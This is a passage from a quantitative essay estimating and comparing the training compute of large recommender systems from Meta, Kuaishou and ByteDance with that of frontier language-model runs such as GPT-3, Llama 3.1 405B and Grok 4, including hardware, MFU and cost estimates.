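(146 × 10^9) × (108 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 180 PF-days.

Rounding to 100 billion FLOP per example gives 169 PF-days. Both estimates are close enough to 160 to confirm that the footnote gives the compute for one pass through the data.

The FLOP count probably covers both the forward and backward passes, judging by the parameter counts. The largest Wukong has 644 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are dense. Both passes together would take 6 FLOP per dense parameter, or 102 billion FLOP per example, which is close to the reported 108 billion. The forward pass alone would take 2 FLOP per dense parameter, or 34 billion.

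The 160 PF-day experiment was very large by the standards of published recommender research. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier scaling study in which the largest recommender model used less than 0.1 PF-days.

### What counts as a day

GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days is about 23 times the run's 160 PF-days, so scaling the run up to a full year would match GPT-3 if the run represented 16 days. Those could be days of running the GPUs or days of user activity in the dataset, and the two can differ a lot when engineers train on stored data.

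Wukong used 128 or 256 H100s per experiment, depending on model size. At 30% MFU, 256 of them would complete 160 PF-days of computation in about two days. Taking 16 days would mean running at about 4% of their peak. The 16 days therefore make more sense as the period the data covered, although this is an inference.

The choice makes a large difference to the annual total. If 160 PF-days of training covers 16 days of user activity, the model needs about 3,650 PF-days to keep up with a year of activity in continuous service. If the same run takes two days on the GPUs and they continue at that speed for a year, the total is about 28,000 PF-days, nearly eight times GPT-3's training compute, but that measures the cluster's capacity rather than what the model needs.

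### The change between versions

In the abstract of version 4, dated 4 June 2024, Zhang and colleagues no longer mention GPT-3 or LLaMa-2 and claim only that the scaling law extends "beyond 100 GFLOP/example" (one GFLOP is 10^9 FLOP). That figure reflects the size of the network and does not depend on how long it is trained.

The comparison is also gone from the full text, along with the projection to a year and the stated total of 160 PF-days. The later text keeps the figures needed to work out a total, including the 146 billion examples and the table of FLOP per example. The conference version by Zhang and colleagues also has a chart of model quality against the training compute of real runs, with an axis labelled from 1 to 100 PF-days. Multiplying the number of examples by the FLOP per example gives about 0.9 PF-days for the smallest Wukong and a little under 200 for the largest.

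Anyone who now cites Wukong as a recommender trained at GPT-3 scale is relying on a comparison that the paper dropped within three months. Zhai and colleagues were still presenting their own comparison in July.

### Is annualising fair?

There is a reasonable case for the one-year cut-off. Any total for continuous training needs a cut-off, and Zhai and colleagues applied the same one to older DLRMs and to their own models, so the two kinds of recommender can at least be compared with each other.

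The better argument is that when engineers update a model instead of retraining it from scratch, its weights in December are the result of every update since January. A full year of computation has therefore gone into one model, just as several weeks of computation went into GPT-3.

However, part of that computation only keeps the model current, and much of what a recommender learned about last year's videos no longer matters. Suppose training from more than 60 days ago had no effect on today's predictions. At 11.6 PF-days per day, the remaining training would total about 700 PF-days, or 19% of GPT-3's training compute. Real models have no such sharp cutoff, and some of what they learn about people's tastes probably lasts for years, but the useful total would still be smaller than the annual one.

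The annualised comparison also counts a year of training for the recommender but only a single run for GPT-3. Zhai and colleagues put that run at one to two months, which works out to about 60 to 120 PF-days per day, or 5 to 10 times the rate at the end of HSTU's ranking axis. A full year at GPT-3's rate would have come to 22,000 to 44,000 PF-days.

The training rate in an experiment may also not last in production, since continuous training usually runs more slowly than offline training. Mudigere and colleagues' model-A would use 280 PF-days in a year at its full offline speed of 0.77 PF-days per day, but it presumably used less in production. The annual figure for a new model similarly assumes that the company will keep training it at the test rate.

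The most serious objection to the comparison is that the annual total is a forecast, while GPT-3's figure comes from a completed training run. A scaling law relates the compute used to train a model to the quality it reached. The best Wukong model reached its measured quality after about 160 PF-days, and the experiment gives no result for 3,640. Zhang and colleagues note that their dataset was still far too small for the large model to converge, so more training would probably have improved it, by an unknown amount.

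A fair summary of the HSTU result is that Meta could use as much compute in a year on one recommender as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The result does not show that Meta trained a recommender as large as GPT-3, whether "large" refers to the dense network or to the training run.

### GPT-3 was already an old yardstick

By the time the two papers appeared, GPT-3 was nearly four years old and far behind the frontier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the training compute of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's. In July 2024, the month of the HSTU presentation, Meta described its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 120 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

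| Training counted | Year published | FLOP | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong, largest run | 2024 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1/23 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| HSTU, one year at the end of the ranking axis | 2024 | 3.65 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2, largest model | 2023 | About 8 × 10^23 | About 2.5 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| Llama 3, largest model | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 |

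At 10^21 FLOP per day, HSTU would have taken 104 years to use as much compute as Meta used to train its language model. Wukong's largest run used about 1/2,700 of that amount.

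## How large have recommender training runs become since 2025?

The largest publicly known training run for a recommender is probably that of GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), which Meta uses to improve ad selection on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has not published GEM's training compute, but judging by the hardware it has disclosed, GEM uses roughly 10^23 FLOP per day of training. That is about a third of GPT-3's total training compute, and at that rate GEM would pass 10^25 FLOP within two to four months. The other recent recommenders whose training compute can be estimated, from Meta, Kuaishou and ByteDance, used less than 10^23 FLOP per run, and most used around 10^22 or less.

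### What Meta has disclosed about GEM

Meta explained in November 2025 that it uses GEM to help train the hundreds of smaller models that select advertisements, rather than to select them directly. The smaller models learn from GEM's predictions, take its internal vectors as inputs or reuse some of its parameters. They have to respond within milliseconds, but GEM can be much larger because no user is waiting for its output. GEM has billions of dense parameters and trillions of sparse ones.

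Meta also announced that a new training system had raised GEM's "effective training FLOPS" 23-fold, with 16 times as many GPUs and 1.43 times the MFU. Since 16 × 1.43 is 22.9, the increase must be in training speed, not in the total compute for a run. Meta did not say how many GPUs it had used before, only that GEM now trained on "thousands of GPUs". If it started from 256, the most that the Wukong team used for an experiment, it would now use 4,096, a guess that fits Meta's description.

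In an August 2026 update, Meta said GEM was training on "several thousand" GPUs of the latest generation. Meta had doubled its MFU to 20–25% over the previous 12 months and increased its training FLOPs fourfold. If computation per second also rose fourfold, the higher MFU accounts for a factor of two, and faster or additional GPUs account for the remaining factor of two. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the peak 16-bit speed of the H100, so Meta may have needed few or no extra GPUs.

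Multiplying the 23-fold and fourfold increases together would be a mistake because the two periods may overlap. The 12 months before August 2026 began about three months before the first announcement.

### An estimate of GEM's compute

With 4,000 GPUs at an MFU of 22%, GEM's daily compute depends on the peak rate of each GPU:

4,000 × 0.22 × (1.2 × 10^15) × 86,400 ≈ 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP per day

4,000 × 0.22 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per day

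GEM's training uses about 1,100 to 2,000 PF-days of compute per day. At that speed, it would use as much compute as Wukong's largest run, from 2024, in two to four hours.

Meta does not name the GPUs in its August post, but they are probably B200s. Meta reports that one of GEM's attention programs runs at 1,145 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and its engineers give the same figure for B200s in a post for PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building neural networks. A B200's nominal peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. But Meta limits each one to 750 watts, and the engineers describe 1,145 × 10^12 FLOP/s as about 97% utilisation of the chip's matrix circuits, which implies a practical peak of about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Meta does not say which peak it uses to calculate MFU, and using the nominal one nearly doubles the estimate.

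GEM does some of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak rate is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. If Meta's 20–25% is a share of the nominal 8-bit peak, the estimate of GEM's computation doubles again, to about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP per day.

"Several thousand" GPUs is also vague. The daily figure falls to 0.6 × 10^23 FLOP with 3,000 GPUs, an MFU of 20% and the lower 16-bit peak, and rises to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP with 8,000 GPUs, an MFU of 25% and the higher peak. At these rates, GEM would take from four weeks to more than five months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

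Meta has not published how long the run lasted, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The following totals assume 4,000 GPUs running without interruption at 22% MFU.

| Days of training | FLOP at the lower peak | FLOP at the higher peak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 90 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 365 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |

Meta updates GEM through continuous online training, but the figure in the full-year row is probably too high for a single model. A model that has caught up with the stored data can train only as fast as new data arrive. Meta also changes GEM's design from time to time. In the third quarter of 2025, it introduced an architecture that doubled the benefit from a given amount of extra data and compute. Meta has not disclosed whether the new version started from scratch or inherited its predecessor's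 parameters.

The amount of data provides a rough check on the daily figure of 10^23 FLOP. Suppose GEM has 2 billion dense parameters and applies all of them to each of 1,000 events in a user's history. At 6 FLOP per parameter per event, one example takes 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP, and 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 8 billion examples. Meta reports billions of user interactions with ads every day, so the estimate is a plausible size. The check is weak because GEM may apply only some of its parameters to each event.

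All of this covers GEM alone. Meta also has to train the student models that learn from GEM's predictions, and run GEM to produce those predictions. It also tests new ideas on lighter versions of GEM, which account for more than half of its experiments.

### Why recommenders reach a lower MFU

An MFU of 20–25% is good for a recommender. *Kunlun*, a paper from Meta (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that earlier models that combined a user's history with other information reached only 3–15%, compared with 40–60% for language models. Kuaishou's older ranking model reached 4.6% in training.

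Much of the problem comes from differences in the length of user histories. Developers of language models can give every GPU sequences of the same length, but the user histories in GEM's data range from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. The simplest remedy is to pad the short ones with blanks to match the longest, but if the average history is half as long as the longest, half of the arithmetic is done on blanks. Meta wrote its own attention software to skip them.

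Skipping the blanks leaves some GPUs with more work than others, and they all have to wait for the slowest before starting the next batch. In each step, the busiest GPU had about 15% more work than the average, so the average GPU was idle about 13% of the time. Meta now sorts small groups of examples by length and combines the longest with the shortest. This made training 4% more efficient.

Some of the calculations also have shapes that GPUs handle inefficiently. A GPU works fastest on a long series of large blocks, because it can fetch the next block while it computes on the current one. In parts of GEM, a long list of entries attends to a list of only 128 or 256. The software works in blocks of 128, so there are only one or two blocks, and little of the fetching can overlap with computation. Engineers writing for PyTorch found that their original program ran 2.6 times slower on production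 data than the best available program did on artificial data. Their redesign roughly doubled its forward-pass speed, and the customised programs together raised the whole model's training throughput by more than 30%.

GEM also has many steps that, like embedding lookups, leave the GPU waiting for memory. These include operations on short vectors and normalisation, which rescales numbers to keep training stable. The thousands of GPUs training GEM must also exchange parameters and results. This communication occupied some of the processing units that would otherwise have done arithmetic, reducing efficiency by up to 15%. Meta moved much of it to separate hardware on the chip, which increased throughput by about 5%.

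Meta summarises these losses by expressing overall MFU as the MFU on a single GPU multiplied by the share of that performance that remains when thousands of GPUs work together. For example, if one GPU reached 30% and the cluster kept three-quarters of that, overall MFU would be 22.5%.

Published MFU figures do not always cover the same thing. Hou and colleagues raised MFU from 17% to 37% on B200s with Kunlun, and according to engineers writing for PyTorch, GEM uses Kunlun's components. GEM's MFU is still only 20–25%, perhaps because that figure includes the losses from running on several thousand GPUs. ByteDance reports 60% for its advertising model, but that figure covers only the backbone network, not the embedding tables and other parts around it.

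### Kunlun and the return on extra compute

Kunlun is a design for advertising models that Meta has deployed in its major ones. Hou and colleagues wanted a reliable scaling law for models that read both a user's history and facts such as location or the content of the advertisement. They measure prediction error by normalized entropy (NE), as the HSTU team did, and fit a line of this form:

NE(C) = NE_0 − η × log(C ÷ C_0)

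Here C is the training compute, C_0 is a baseline amount, NE_0 is the error at that baseline and η is the slope. The claim that Kunlun "doubles scaling efficiency" means that its η is twice that of the best earlier design, not that it needs half the compute. With twice the slope, an improvement that used to take 100 times the baseline compute takes 10 times, and one that used to take 4 times takes 2 times.

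Hou and colleagues treat MFU as one component of this efficiency, which is a little confusing because a higher MFU shortens a run without changing C, the number of FLOP in it. It is clearer to say that Kunlun learns more from each FLOP and, separately, gets about 2.2 times as many FLOP per second from each GPU.

Both gains make larger runs more attractive. Meta reports a similar relation for LLaTTE, the part of GEM that processes user histories, with "no signs of saturation". Under this relation, each doubling of compute reduces the error by the same amount, so improvements continue, but each one takes twice as much compute as the one before.

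### A better HSTU with less arithmetic

ULTRA-HSTU, Meta's successor to HSTU, ranks videos on a service that reaches billions of people. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course et al., 2026) describes an 18-layer version that processes histories of about 16,000 events and trains on several hundred H100s. Ding, Course and colleagues believe it is one of the largest models of its kind in use.

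They do not give a training total, but their benchmark allows an estimate. The largest model used 0.639 × 10^12 FLOP per training example, and the dataset had over 6 billion examples, of which 85% were for training. One pass through them takes

(6 × 10^9) × 0.85 × (0.639 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP,

or 38 PF-days, about 1% of GPT-3's training compute.

The FLOP figure appears to include the backward pass. On a small public dataset, Ding and colleagues report three times as many FLOP for training as for inference, which is the usual ratio. An estimate based on the network's size also supports this reading. With vectors of 512 numbers, each layer has about 1.3 million weights if it follows the original HSTU design, so 18 layers have about 24 million. The training method shortens the longest histories to around 4,400 events, and 6 × (24 × 10^6) × 4,400 is 0.63 × 10^12. The match with the reported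 figure is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out attention and ignores the fact that some layers run on only part of the history.

In the same benchmark, the largest version of the original HSTU used 1.584 × 10^12 FLOP per example, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in total. It reduced prediction error by 0.44% relative to the baseline, whereas ULTRA-HSTU reduced it by 0.78% with 60% less computation. Much of the saving comes from semi-local attention, in which each event attends only to a window of nearby events and a second window elsewhere in the history. FLOP counts from different years are therefore a poor guide to which model is better.

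The deployed model's training run was probably larger than the benchmark run. At an MFU of 30%, 512 H100s would finish the benchmark's 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP in about six hours, so Meta would hardly need hundreds of GPUs for long if the production run were no larger. Ding and colleagues do not state how much data the production model used.

### Kuaishou's OneRec

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou recommender that replaces the usual series of retrieval and ranking models with a single network. OneRec represents each video as three tokens that describe it in increasing detail. An encoder processes the user's viewing history, and a decoder generates the tokens of a video to recommend, much as a language model generates words. At the time of the report, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps.

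OneRec uses ten times as many FLOP as the ranking model it replaced, but its training MFU is 5.2 times as high (23.7%, up from 4.6%). If the tenfold increase applies to training, each example takes only about twice as much GPU time as before.

The model with 0.935 billion parameters converged after about 100 billion examples. At three tokens each, that makes 300 billion tokens. Anyone who applied the language-model shortcut would get

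6 × (0.935 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

This estimate is probably far too low, because the 300 billion tokens describe only the videos to be predicted, and OneRec does most of its computation on the viewing histories.

The FLOP per example gives a better estimate. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou tested two encoder-decoder models of about 1 billion parameters in the style of the first OneRec. They used 204 and 296 billion FLOP per example, or 2.0–3.0 × 10^22 FLOP over 100 billion examples. Unlike these test models, the first OneRec kept many of its parameters in decoder "experts" and used only two of every 24 at a time. Its encoder may also have been smaller, so the true figure may be lower.

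The hardware offers a second route. Kuaishou trained on 90 servers with eight "flagship GPUs" each, or 720 in all, and processed about 18 billion examples a day. At that rate, 100 billion examples take 5.6 days. If the GPUs had the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia A100, the total is

720 × 0.237 × (312 × 10^12) × 5.6 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP,

in good agreement with the first estimate. With the peak of an H100 it would be about 8 × 10^22. Kuaishou does not name the GPU, and it may not have used all 720 for one model, so the fairest statement is that the run took roughly 2–8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 6–26% of GPT-3's training compute.

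Kuaishou also trained a model with 2.633 billion parameters. After the initial run, the company keeps training OneRec on live data and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its recommendations. For 1% of users, the system generates 512 candidate videos each time and scores them with a separate model. The estimates above exclude all of this.

### OneRec-V2 grew while its computation fell

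Kuaishou found that 97.66% of the first OneRec's computation went into processing the user's history and the rest into generating the recommendation. OneRec-V2 therefore drops the encoder that processed the history. Its decoder uses a simple representation of the history instead, and nearly all of the computation goes into the three tokens that represent the recommended video.

At about 1 billion parameters, this reduced the computation from 296 billion to 19 billion FLOP per example, or by 94%, and the model predicted slightly better. Kuaishou used the saving to train models of up to 8 billion parameters. The usual rule gives a good estimate for this design because the model processes only three tokens per example:

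6 × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 144 × 10^9 FLOP per example.

The 8-billion-parameter model thus needs about half as much computation per example as an older design with 1 billion parameters.

The experiments used data from 10 to 14 August 2025. If Kuaishou had trained on every example from those five days, at the earlier rate of 18 billion a day, the largest model would have taken

(90 × 10^9) × (144 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

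or 150 PF-days. Kuaishou used only a sample of the data and did not publish the fraction, so this is a ceiling.

The gains from adding parameters shrank as the models grew. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.57 with 0.1 billion parameters to 3.27 with 1 billion, but only from 3.20 to 3.19 between 4 billion and 8 billion. Kuaishou's fitted curve levels off at 3.13 for that amount of data. A model with 4 billion parameters that used 0.5 billion of them for each token reached 3.22, slightly better than an ordinary model with 2 billion. Kuaishou chose a model with 1 billion parameters for its live service, so the "8B" in descriptions of OneRec-V2 refers to an experiment.

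### ByteDance's TokenMixer-Large

ByteDance, the owner of the Chinese video app Douyin, has published the largest dense parameter counts among these systems. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports offline experiments with ranking models of 15 billion parameters for advertising, 7 billion for e-commerce and 4 billion for live streaming. The versions that serve users have 7 billion, 4 billion and 2 billion respectively. These counts exclude embeddings.

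TokenMixer-Large converts the facts about a user and an item into a set of vectors, which the team calls tokens, and gives each token its own weights. A dense version therefore uses each weight once per example, so it does less arithmetic per parameter than a language model, which applies the same weights to every token of text.

The e-commerce model has 7.6 billion parameters and uses 49.0 × 10^12 FLOP for a batch of 2,048 examples, or 24 billion FLOP per example. That is about 3 FLOP per parameter, whereas a full training step should need 6. The team may have counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, in which case the true figure is twice as high.

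For the live-streaming model, Jiang and colleagues also describe how much data training needed. A model with 2.3 billion parameters took 60 days of data to converge, and the dataset contained 17 billion examples per day:

60 × (17 × 10^9) × 6 × (2.3 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The team's apparent method of counting would give about half that total. The higher figure is about 163 PF-days, almost the same as Wukong's largest run. At an MFU of 30%, the 256 GPUs that ByteDance used for live streaming could complete a run of that size in about two days if they were as fast as H100s.

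The e-commerce data contain 400 million examples per day over two years. Training the 7.6-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 0.7–1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, again depending on how the team counted. If 60 days of data were enough there too, training would take a twelfth of that. The advertising data contain 300 million examples per day, but Jiang and colleagues do not say how many days of data the 15-billion-parameter model trained on. At 6 FLOP per parameter, training on two years of data would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training on 60 days would take about 1.6 × 10^21.

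Larger models also needed more data. A live-streaming model with 90 million parameters converged after training on 14 days of data, while one with 2.3 billion parameters needed 60 days. Parameters grew 26-fold and data more than fourfold, so training compute grew about 110-fold. Some of this growth is avoidable. A 4.6-billion-parameter e-commerce model that used half of its parameters at a time was as accurate as one that used all of them, with half the FLOP.

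### The runs compared

The developers did not publish a training total for any of these systems. GEM's estimated compute for a single day is larger than the estimate for any other run, but its total is the least certain because the number of training days is unknown.

| System | Date | Dense parameters | Training hardware | Training compute in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM (Meta) | August 2026 | Billions | Several thousand GPUs, probably B200s | 0.9–1.7 × 10^23 per day | Daily rate derived, total unknown |
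| Kunlun (Meta) | February 2026 | Unknown | B200s | Unknown | Unknown |
| ULTRA-HSTU (Meta), benchmark | February 2026 | About 24 million, derived | Hundreds of H100s | 3.3 × 10^21 | Derived |
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | June 2025 | 0.935 billion | 720 GPUs of an unnamed type | 2–8 × 10^22 | Derived |
| OneRec-V2 (Kuaishou), largest test | August 2025 | 8 billion | Unknown | At most 1.3 × 10^22 | Derived |
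| TokenMixer-Large (ByteDance), live streaming | 2026 | 2.3 billion | 256 GPUs of an unnamed type | 0.7–1.4 × 10^22 | Derived |
| TokenMixer-Large (ByteDance), e-commerce | 2026 | 7.6 billion | 64 GPUs of an unnamed type | Up to 1.3 × 10^22 | Derived |
| TokenMixer-Large (ByteDance), advertising | 2026 | 15 billion | 256 GPUs of an unnamed type | 0.16–2 × 10^22, for 60 days to two years of data | Derived, data period unknown |

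## How far are the largest recommender runs from frontier language-model runs?

By the estimate above, a month of GEM's training uses 2.7–5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest known language-model run used roughly 100 to 190 times as much. The gap is smaller against 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. That level is 20 to 37 times GEM's monthly training compute and two or three times its training compute over a full year. The other recent recommenders with enough published detail for an estimate fall short of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 100,000.

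### What frontier language models use

The largest Llama 3 model, usually called Llama 3.1 405B, is a firm reference point from 2024 because Meta published how many parameters and training tokens it used. Those numbers give a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading laboratories now usually keep such details secret, so most later figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains public databases of AI training compute.

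| Model | Year | Training compute in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimate from hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative estimate |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimate from hardware and training time |
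| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimate |
| Most Claude models (Anthropic) | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Developer's statement |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so a larger run may well exist.

When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. When Epoch AI tested the method by hiding each known total in turn and estimating it, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The method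 overestimates compute for developers that get more capability from each FLOP than their competitors.

Anthropic now believes that outsiders made this kind of mistake about its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes him as adding that many of the models used "considerably less". It also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as well as the initial training on text.

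According to the disclosure, a typical Claude model of 2026 used at most 10^26 FLOP, no more than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The gap between GEM and such a model is therefore at least 0.7 orders of magnitude smaller than the gap between GEM and Grok 4. For many Claude models it is smaller still, because 10^26 is an upper limit.

But the statement is only about "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting it, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. The statement also covers only one company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It therefore makes sense to compare recommenders with both 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4's total.

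### One run against one run

In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B used about 2,700 times as much compute as Wukong's largest run. This is the best-documented ratio, and it is fairly secure because both totals follow from published model and dataset sizes. In 2025, Grok 4 used roughly 6,000 to 25,000 times as much compute as Kuaishou's OneRec, with most of that range due to uncertainty about Kuaishou's GPUs.

GEM is much closer, but how close depends on how long it trained, which has not been published. At the estimated rate, a 90-day run would use between a twelfth and a seventh of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 1.6 to 3 years, and matching Grok 4 would take 8 to 15 years. Even at the highest daily rate estimated above, 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take more than eight months. The evidence is good enough to conclude that a GEM run of one to three months is well below the largest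 language-model runs, but not to tell whether the gap is a factor of 30 or a factor of 200.

### A year of GEM against one run

A full year of GEM's training would come to 3.3–6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 0.9 to 1.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's description of GEM as training at "LLM scale" is therefore fair by 2024 standards if a full year of training is counted.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 1.6 to 3 times as much compute as a year of training GEM, and Grok 4's training used 8 to 15 times as much. These ratios assume that Meta trains one version of GEM all year at the full rate, which it may not do.

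The annual ratios also rest on the assumption that a language model stops training when its developer releases it. Nesov infers from loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies probably continue the initial training of existing models, so a later release may build on the compute of an earlier one. If so, a year of training a recommender should be compared with a year of training one language model, and the annual ratios understate the gap.

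### One fleet against another

The total computing power used for recommenders and for language models is also much closer than that of single runs, though the figures for whole fleets are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts chips in H100 equivalents, weighting each chip by its peak 8-bit speed. It estimates that Meta was operating the equivalent of 1.72 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that 52% of them served Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops language models. That leaves about 830,000 for the core business, chiefly recommenders. The estimate excludes Meta's own MTIA chips.

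Those 830,000 H100 equivalents both train models and serve users, and Meta has not published the split for 2025. Meta previously devoted 30% of its AI power to training and experimentation combined, which would mean about 250,000 H100 equivalents. If half of the fleet now trains models, that would be about 410,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents on the same date, split about evenly between research and serving users. That would leave about 870,000 for training and experiments, 2 to 3.5 times as many as Meta had for recommenders. If recommenders reach an MFU of 20% and language models 40%, OpenAI's research chips would perform 4 to 7 times as many FLOP as Meta's recommender chips over the same period.

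The true ratio of chips could be quite different. Epoch AI's 90% range for the Superintelligence Labs' share is 33% to 81%, which alone puts the ratio between about 1.5 and about 9. These estimates support little more than the conclusion that the two fleets are within roughly an order of magnitude of each other.

| What is compared | Recommender | Language models | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
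| One run, 2024 | Wukong | Llama 3.1 405B | 2,700 | 3.4 |
| One run, 2025 | OneRec | Grok 4 | 6,000–25,000 | 3.8–4.4 |
| One run, 2026 | GEM, assuming 30 days | 10^26 FLOP | 20–37 | 1.3–1.6 |
| One run, 2026 | GEM, assuming 30 days | Grok 4 | 100–190 | 2.0–2.3 |
| A year against one run | GEM, 365 days | 10^26 FLOP | 1.6–3 | 0.2–0.5 |
| A year against one run | GEM, 365 days | Grok 4 | 8–15 | 0.9–1.2 |
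| Training fleets, in chips, end of 2025 | Meta's recommenders | OpenAI | 2–3.5 | 0.3–0.5 |

The recommender and language-model fleets are much closer in size than the largest training runs because Meta divides its recommender computing among many models and also uses it to serve users. GEM's training uses 4,000 B200s, equivalent to about 9,000 H100s, or about 1% of the chips that Epoch AI assigns to Meta's core business. By contrast, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 to train frontier language models was about 15% of all its AI computing at the time.

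Language-model developers also use a lot of computing power on work that never becomes a product, so the contrast is not absolute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Is the gap closing?

GEM's training FLOPs grew fourfold in the 12 months to August 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. If GEM kept growing 4 times a year and language models 5 times, the ratio between the two would rise by a quarter each year and take about ten years to grow tenfold. If language models also grew 4 times a year, the low end of the range, the ratio would not change.

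These two rates may measure different things, though. Meta writes of "total training FLOPs" but gives the figure in a discussion of hardware speed, so it could refer to computation per second. The language-model trend covers whole runs, which have also been getting longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If that share also applies to the fivefold growth, the rate of computation during a run grew by only

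5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9 times a year,

and GEM's fourfold growth would be faster. A single year at one company is thin evidence against a trend of several years, in any case.

The published records suggest a bigger change. In early 2024, the largest language-model run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,600 times Wukong's compute. In August 2026, Grok 4's compute was 100 to 190 times that of a month of GEM, so the gap had shrunk more than tenfold. Some of the shrinkage is probably due to what Meta chose to publish. Wukong's run was a research experiment, while GEM is a production model, and Meta may have trained larger recommenders in 2024 without describing them.

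The fivefold trend is also a poor guide to how much compute individual developers use now. Extending it from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 gives about 9 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, some 90 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of 2026's Claude models stayed under. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic's disclosure makes that look high, although other developers could still train enough models to reach it.

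If typical frontier models stayed near 10^26 FLOP and GEM's compute kept quadrupling, a month of GEM's training would reach that level in a little over two years. But frontier models seem unlikely to stay there. Nesov guesses that a training run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 300 to 550 times GEM's month. Anthropic is also spending more on compute. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

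GEM's growth will be hard to repeat in the same way, because a factor of two in the fourfold increase came from doubling MFU to 20–25%. Meta expects to double MFU again, which would bring GEM to 40–50%, where language models already are. After that, further growth would have to come mainly from more or faster chips. Meta has plenty of chips, so the limits are more likely to be the supply of fresh data and whether each doubling of compute still earns enough from advertisers to justify it.

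### What equal FLOP would leave unequal

Suppose a recommender and a language model were each trained with 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s. The recommender would need 12.8 million GPU-hours at an MFU of 22%, and the language model would need 7 million at 40%. Epoch AI's documentation quotes a survey price of $1.30 per H100-hour for long rentals in August 2025. At that price, the recommender would cost about $17 million to train and the language model about $9 million, because the recommender's chips would spend more of their time waiting.

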